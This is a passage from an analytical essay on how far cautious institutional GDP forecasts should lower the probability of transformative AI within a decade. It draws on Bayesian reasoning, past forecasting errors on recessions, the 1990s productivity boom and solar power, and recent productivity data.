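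The institutions also agree with one another unusually closely. Eight of the nine medium-term baselines in the comparison were between 1.9 and 2.1 percent. These came from the Federal Reserve, the CBO, the IMF, the OECD, Goldman Sachs, the consultancy Deloitte, the Conference Board (a business research group) and a survey of professional forecasters. The middle half of the individual economists' answers ranged from 2.0 to 3.0 percent. Herding would make the institutions' forecasts cluster this tightly, but one would also expect them to cluster when institutions estimate trend growth from the same data and several of the published numbers already average many people's views.

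Political incentives don't always favour caution. The ninth baseline, 2.8 percent, was the one clear outlier, and it came from the White House's Office of Management and Budget. The office has an obvious reason to be optimistic, because a president's budget looks more affordable if growth is high. It also has a more defensible reason for a higher forecast, because it normally assumes that Congress will pass the president's policies.

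Scenarios are harder to explain by forecasters' beliefs alone. The economists' median forecast of annual growth for 2025 to 2029 was 0.8 percentage points higher if AI progress was rapid, which would leave the American economy about 4 percent larger after five years than it would otherwise be. The IMF's October boom scenario raises world GDP by only 0.6 percent by 2029. The comparison is rough because one figure is for the United States and the other is for the world, but the IMF could have modelled a much larger boom without going beyond what ordinary economists consider possible.

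That argument doesn't work against the World Bank, whose highest scenario adds 1.9 points a year, more than the median economist expected from rapid progress. It also doesn't show that economists want a scenario with growth above 10 percent, which most of them consider very unlikely. But institutions publish scenarios to explore unlikely events, and they model stock market crashes without giving a probability. One possible reason for treating very fast growth differently is the risk of ridicule. The Dallas Fed's singularity chart brought the bank unusual publicity but also ridicule, and an institution whose forecasts influence interest rates has more to lose from ridicule than it gains from attention.

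### Evidence that would separate belief from incentives

The most direct test would be to ask economists at the IMF, central banks and budget offices for anonymous forecasts and compare them with the published ones. If the median anonymous forecasts were also about 2 percent, incentives would explain little of the baseline. The survey should also include a question about the probability of growth above 10 percent. An answer of one in a thousand would be a good reason to leave such growth out of the scenarios, but one in twenty would suggest that forecasters omit it for reasons other than thinking it unlikely.

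Economists who change jobs could provide similar evidence. If their forecasts rose soon after they left an official institution, without major news about AI, the old job had probably kept those forecasts low. A rise could also reflect the views of new colleagues, so researchers would need to compare many moves, including some into official institutions.

The Federal Reserve releases its staff's internal forecasts about five years after the meetings they were written for. In the early 2030s, researchers will be able to see whether the staff in 2026 studied the possibility of very fast growth but kept it out of public view, or never considered it.

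Researchers can already test how forecasts respond to news about AI. In February 2026, Karger and colleagues put some of their main survey's questions to a separate expert panel. The median economist on that panel gave rapid AI progress a 20 percent chance, twice the median in the main survey. The panels had different members, so AI news may not explain all of the difference. But the median growth forecast for 2025 to 2029 was 2.5 percent in both, even though these economists had no official baseline to protect.

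## Whether cautious forecasts are evidence against near-term transformative AI

Most economists who publish modest growth forecasts probably believe them. Someone who thinks transformative AI could arrive within ten years therefore has to decide how much to defer to these economists. That depends more on whether their institutions would have published different forecasts if transformative AI were close than on how many institutions agree.

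### How far a modest forecast should move a probability

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. It is simplest with odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't:

new odds = old odds × (chance of a modest forecast if transformative AI is near ÷ chance of a modest forecast if it is not)

The likelihood ratio is the probability that institutions publish modest forecasts if transformative AI is near, divided by the probability that they do so if it isn't. Suppose somebody starts with a 20 percent probability that it will arrive within ten years, which is odds of 0.25. Suppose also that institutions always publish modest forecasts when it isn't near, and that when it is near they foresee it and forecast much faster growth 10 percent of the time. The ratio is then 0.9, so modest forecasts lower the odds to 0.225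 and the probability to about 18 percent. If institutions would foresee it 70 percent of the time, the ratio is 0.3 and the probability falls to about 7 percent.

| Starting probability | Ratio of 1 | Ratio of 0.9 | Ratio of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 5 percent | 4.5 percent | 1.6 percent |
| 20 percent | 20 percent | 18 percent | 7 percent |
| 50 percent | 50 percent | 47 percent | 23 percent |

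Forecasters can take transformative AI seriously and still leave it out of their baseline, which usually describes the most likely outcome. One who gave it a 40 percent chance would still publish ordinary growth. This makes cautious forecasts weaker evidence against near-term transformative AI.

Nobody can measure the ratio for transformative AI, which has never arrived. But forecasters' record on earlier breaks in trend gives some idea of how much they notice in advance.

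### Recessions and booms

Recessions are the best-documented breaks. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) compares growth forecasts for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014 with actual growth. It counts any year in which output fell as a recession, which gives 153 recessions in 1,306 country-years, or 11.7 percent. The table uses the paper's counts for the average private forecast, and the last two rows are calculated from them.

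| | Forecast in April of the year before | Forecast in October of the year itself |
|---|---|---|
| Recessions missed, out of 153 | 148 | 35 |
| False alarms, out of 1,153 other years | 8 | 33 |
| Likelihood ratio of a forecast of growth | 0.97 | 0.24 |
| Chance of a recession after a forecast of growth | 11.4 percent | 3.0 percent |

The IMF did about as badly, missing 147 recessions in its forecasts from April of the year before and 40 in those from October of the recession year. So an early forecast of growth was almost no evidence that growth would follow, but a late one was good evidence. Using a ratio of 0.9 for AI means assuming that institutions can foresee its effects better than they foresaw the next year's recessions. Using 0.3 means assuming that they can see ten years ahead nearly as well as they see a recession in October of the same year.

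Early recession forecasts were rare but informative. Private forecasters predicted only 13 recessions by April of the year before, and five of them (38 percent) happened, more than three times the usual rate of recessions. An IMF baseline with 8 percent growth in the United States would be much stronger evidence for transformative AI than the current baseline is against it.

Forecasters usually did cut their forecasts before a recession, but by far too little. They made cuts between April and October of the preceding year in 134 of the 153 cases. An and colleagues found that revisions tend to continue in the same direction. Across all years, a one-point revision was followed by another of about 0.35 points in the private forecasts and 0.21 points in the IMF's. The direction of a forecast's revisions can therefore be more informative than its level. During 2026, the IMF raised its forecast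 of American growth in 2027 from 2.0 to 2.3 percent, largely because of investment in AI, but such investment could also rise in a bubble.

Forecasters missed booms as well. An and colleagues counted a year as a boom if growth was more than one standard deviation above the country's average. Their list includes the United States from 1997 to 1999 and China from 2005 to 2007. Even in December of a boom year, the average forecast was about 1.5 percentage points too low. But China's average growth was already very high, so missing a boom there is a smaller failure than not realising that a poor country could grow by 8 or 10 percent a year.

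Transformative AI should be easier to see coming than a recession in one respect, because anyone can watch AI models improve from month to month, while a recession can follow a sudden shock. But it may be harder to forecast in another, because forecasters have lived through many recessions and never through explosive growth.

### The productivity rise of the late 1990s

The mid-1990s are a closer parallel, because American productivity growth picked up then and computers were a large part of the reason. Krane (2003), an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, compared forecasts from that period with what happened. The table shows the CBO's forecasts from the start of each year, in percent. The last row comes from *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2004).

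| | 1996 | 1997 | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of GDP growth that year | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| GDP growth, as first fully estimated | 3.1 | 3.7 | 4.3 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 0.5 |
| GDP growth, as revised by 2002 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 4.8 | 4.3 | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| Forecast of long-run productivity growth | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.7 |

The Federal Reserve, the White House and private forecasters did little better than the CBO. On average they expected growth of 2.1 to 2.3 percent a year from 1996 to 1999, but the economy grew by 4.4 percent a year. Krane found that they treated each surprise as temporary, as they usually do, and kept returning to their old estimate of the trend. Early data also understated the boom. Statisticians first estimated 1996 growth at 3.1 percent and later raised the estimate to 4.1 percent.

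The forecasters finally raised their long-run estimates around 2000, just before the economy weakened. Anyone who had kept to the old forecast of a little over 2 percent would have been almost exactly right about 2000, while the forecasters who had raised theirs because of the boom were too high. In early 2001, several put long-run growth at 3.1 to 3.4 percent, and output barely grew that year. But they weren't wrong to revise. The CBO's estimate of productivity growth settled at 2.2 percent, well above the 1.2 percent it had used in 1997.

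Official forecasters were just as slow to notice when productivity growth fell. In 1970 the White House's Council of Economic Advisers put trend productivity growth at 2.8 percent. The trend had already begun to fall or soon would, but the council did not lower its estimate to 2.4 percent until 1974, or to 1.5 percent until 1979. Consensus Economics' *The Growth Forecast Puzzle* describes a similar pattern in long-term growth forecasts for many countries. These rose from an average of 3 percent in 1998 to 3.4 percent in 2007, and forecasters then cut them by an average of 1.4 points by 2018. In each case forecasters expected the recent past to continue, an error that produces forecasts that are too high about as readily as ones that are too low.

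Edge and colleagues found that a simple rule reproduces the American productivity forecasts well. Each year, economists shift their estimate of the trend by about 11.5 percent of the gap between that estimate and the latest growth figure. At this rate, their estimate reflects less than half of a lasting change after five years. They have good reason to adjust slowly, because productivity growth ordinarily varies from year to year by about as much as the trend shifted in the 1970s and 1990s.

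Institutions learn slowly from noisy growth data, so they could miss the early effects of AI for several years. But they would quickly recognise explosive growth once it had begun, because a jump to 10 percent would stand out from the noise.

### Solar power and predicted booms that didn't come

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, has the best-known record of underestimating a technology. Its 2018 baseline scenario showed annual solar installations declining steadily until 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). In fact, the world added 605 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2025, 12 percent more than in 2024, according to IEA figures reported in pv magazine USA's *Solar PV led world energy demand growth in 2025* (2026).

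*A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes how the IEA kept repeating the error by raising the starting point of its projection every year to match the latest installations, then drawing a roughly flat line from there. A forecaster could easily do the same with AI by annually updating the share of firms that use it while assuming that its abilities will stay about the same.

The IEA's more ambitious scenarios had a similar problem. In pv magazine, Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer of LUT University reviewed the agency's outlooks from 1993 to 2022 and found that all of them largely underestimated renewable electricity, especially solar. In the 2022 scenario for net-zero carbon emissions by 2050, annual solar installations peak at 657 gigawatts in 2040. Actual installations were already within 10% of that peak in 2025. Scenarios meant to explore the extremes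 can therefore be too narrow for the same reasons as the baseline.

The same outlooks were mostly accurate about total energy demand. An agency can be good at forecasting a total and bad at forecasting a small part of it that doubles every few years, because for a long time the small part hardly affects the total. For the same reason, errors about AI have so far had little effect on the accuracy of GDP forecasts, but they would affect it much more if AI started doing a large share of the economy's work.

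Solar panels are also a biased example, since people study the IEA's solar forecasts because solar boomed. Technologies become critical partly by doing better than people expected, so the same bias affects the claim in *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026) that energy forecasts have "systematically underestimated the technologies most critical to decarbonisation". A fair test would include every technology that someone predicted would take off.

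The IEA provides a counterexample with solar thermal power, which uses mirrors to concentrate sunlight into heat for a generator. Dismissing this technology would have been right, although dismissing solar panels would have been badly wrong. In 2009 and 2010 the IEA expected 147 gigawatts of solar thermal capacity by 2020. By the time of a later roadmap, the world had 4 gigawatts, and the IEA said the milestone would take another seven to ten years, according to Carbon Brief's *IEA four charts that show what a solar powered future looks like*.

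Forecasters in the US energy department have been both too optimistic and too pessimistic about solar power. The Breakthrough Institute's *Solar Power* traces their forecasts back to 1979 and finds that they swung from optimism to strong pessimism and then back to optimism. The early optimism was premature, since solar still supplied only 0.07 percent of American electricity in 2010.

These cases show that a cautious forecast often looks the same whether or not a boom is coming, so it is weak evidence either way. They don't show that official forecasters are usually too cautious about technology.

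### How many separate opinions there are

Weak evidence adds up if there is enough of it. If the eight institutional estimates compared earlier were independent, and each had a likelihood ratio of 0.9, they would together lower a 20 percent probability to about 10 percent. With a ratio of 0.3, they would lower it to about one in 61,000, and similar numbers from eight groups of economists would not justify that much confidence.

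The estimates are far from independent. Acemoglu and Goldman's economists both started from O\*NET. The OECD's economists followed Acemoglu's method, and the World Bank and BIS figures summarise other people's studies. Acemoglu used exposure data produced by GPT-4, so any errors in GPT-4's classification of which tasks AI could do would also affect every summary that includes his result.

Statisticians have a formula for how many independent estimates a group of overlapping ones is worth:

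n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × correlation between their errors)

An and colleagues found that the errors in private and IMF growth forecasts had a correlation above 0.9. At a correlation of 0.9, eight forecasts carry as much information as about 1.1 independent ones. Estimates of AI's effect vary more than ordinary growth forecasts, so their correlation is probably lower, but even at 0.5 the eight are equivalent to only 1.8. Treating them as one or two independent opinions is about right. With two opinions and a likelihood ratio of 0.9 for each, the 20 percent probability falls to about 17 percent.

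The research predicting very fast growth has the same weakness, since Korinek, Davidson, Trammell and Halperin have written much of it, often together. Ten papers by overlapping groups of authors should count as less than ten times the evidence of one.

Investors' expectations are a more independent source of evidence. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that if investors expected extremely rapid growth, real interest rates would rise before it arrived. Barhoumi and colleagues cite this work and see only "limited evidence" that markets expect such growth soon.

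### Estimates that assume the answer

Many of the estimates are even weaker evidence about when transformative AI will arrive than the record of official forecasts would suggest, because they assume a level of AI ability instead of forecasting it. An economist who multiplies the tasks that GPT-4 could do by the time that GPT-3.5 saved will get the same result whether AI that can do most human work is three years away or thirty. The likelihood ratio between those two possibilities is therefore exactly 1, which means the result isn't evidence for either.

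Some economists argue that AI will remain limited, and their arguments are evidence against near-term transformative AI. Acemoglu expects slow progress on hard tasks because they often give no clear sign of whether an attempt has succeeded. That is a claim about the technology, and people can test it against what new models do. The 0.53 percent figure he derives from it adds no evidence beyond the argument and the test results.

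The IMF's workshop organisers, by contrast, assumed rapid progress in AI and asked what would follow, so their paths are not evidence that progress will be rapid. Barhoumi and colleagues do report that some people in the technology industry now consider eight to ten years a conservative estimate for AGI, and they reproduce a chart from the forecasting site Metaculus in which the expected date has moved closer, but these views come from outside the IMF. Official economists mostly borrow other people's estimates of when such AI will arrive or don't address the question.

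### Reasons to give the forecasts weight

Official economists know a great deal about how changes in one part of an economy affect the whole. Engineers who see a model write a program in a minute may expect software companies to become hundreds of times as productive, but economists have good grounds to doubt this, based on the weak-link argument. Their expertise is a good reason to distrust growth forecasts that simply extrapolate AI test scores.

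Breaks in growth are also rare. Between 1948 and 2003, the American productivity trend clearly shifted only twice, by roughly 1.5 percentage points each time. Even with all those years of data, a standard test for a single break in nonfarm productivity gave a result that would occur about one time in ten if there had been no break. Forecasters who assume the trend will continue are right in most years.

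But this history should affect the estimate only once. If somebody arrived at 20 percent after considering 150 years of steady growth, forecasts that extrapolate from the same 150 years give them no new evidence. If they arrived at 20 percent only by watching AI improve, the history of growth is a reason to lower their estimate, but they could have learned that history from a textbook instead of an IMF forecast.

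The productivity data so far look fairly ordinary. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (November 2026) gave the first estimate of growth in American output per hour over the year to the third quarter. The bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) raised that estimate to 2.4 percent in December. Productivity has grown by 2.3 percent a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5 percent in the previous business cycle and 2.2 percent since 1947. So growth has recovered from a weak period to about its long-run average.

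The detailed figures are mixed. Output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter alone, the fastest since 2020, but the first estimate was 3.6 percent, and a figure that changes this much within weeks is weak evidence. Over the year, productivity rose 5.0 percent in corporations outside finance and fell 0.1 percent in manufacturing. Labour's share of business output was 52.7 percent, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Automation would lower that share, but so would anything else that raised profits faster than pay.

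Shenk wrote in May that sceptics were "winning on points". AI adoption was below 10 percent in most industries, pay gaps between occupations weren't narrowing, and patents per researcher showed no upturn. Shenk also pointed out that people who expect explosive growth aren't making a claim about 2026.

The data so far are already evidence against GATE's default path, in which the world economy grows by 23 percent in 2027. But they give almost no indication of which scenario from Korinek and colleagues is right, because the modest and extreme ones start from the same point in mid-2026 and diverge only later. Productivity data from 2028 or 2029 should therefore be far more informative than today's, though a smaller acceleration, like the one in the 1990s, could still take years to confirm.

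### When AI arrives and what it then does to growth

Economists' expertise bears much more on what AI would do to the economy than on when it will be able to do most human work. Transformative AI, as defined here, requires both that ability and effects as large as those of the industrial revolution. The probability of it within ten years is therefore a product:

chance that AI able to do most work arrives in time × chance that the effects are that large in time, if it arrives

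Suppose someone sees a 40 percent chance that AI will soon be able to do human work, and a 50 percent chance of explosive growth if it can. Multiplying these gives a 20 percent chance of both. If official economists then persuade them that bottlenecks and slow adoption would hold growth back, they might lower the 50 percent to 30, and the product falls to 12 percent. The 40 percent stays the same, because arguments about power lines, licensing or the elasticity of substitution don't bear on how soon AI will be able to do that work.

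I would treat official opinion mainly as evidence about the second factor, and would not give it too much weight even there. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues gave a median forecast of only about 3.5 percent growth even if AI progress was rapid. That is a real disagreement with the models and should be taken seriously. The institutions' published numbers are weaker evidence about that factor, since most of them don't cover an economy in which AI can do most of the work.

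In the example, there is also a 28 percent chance that such AI arrives without transforming the economy within the decade. In that case, the IMF's growth forecasts could be accurate even though machines could do most people's jobs.
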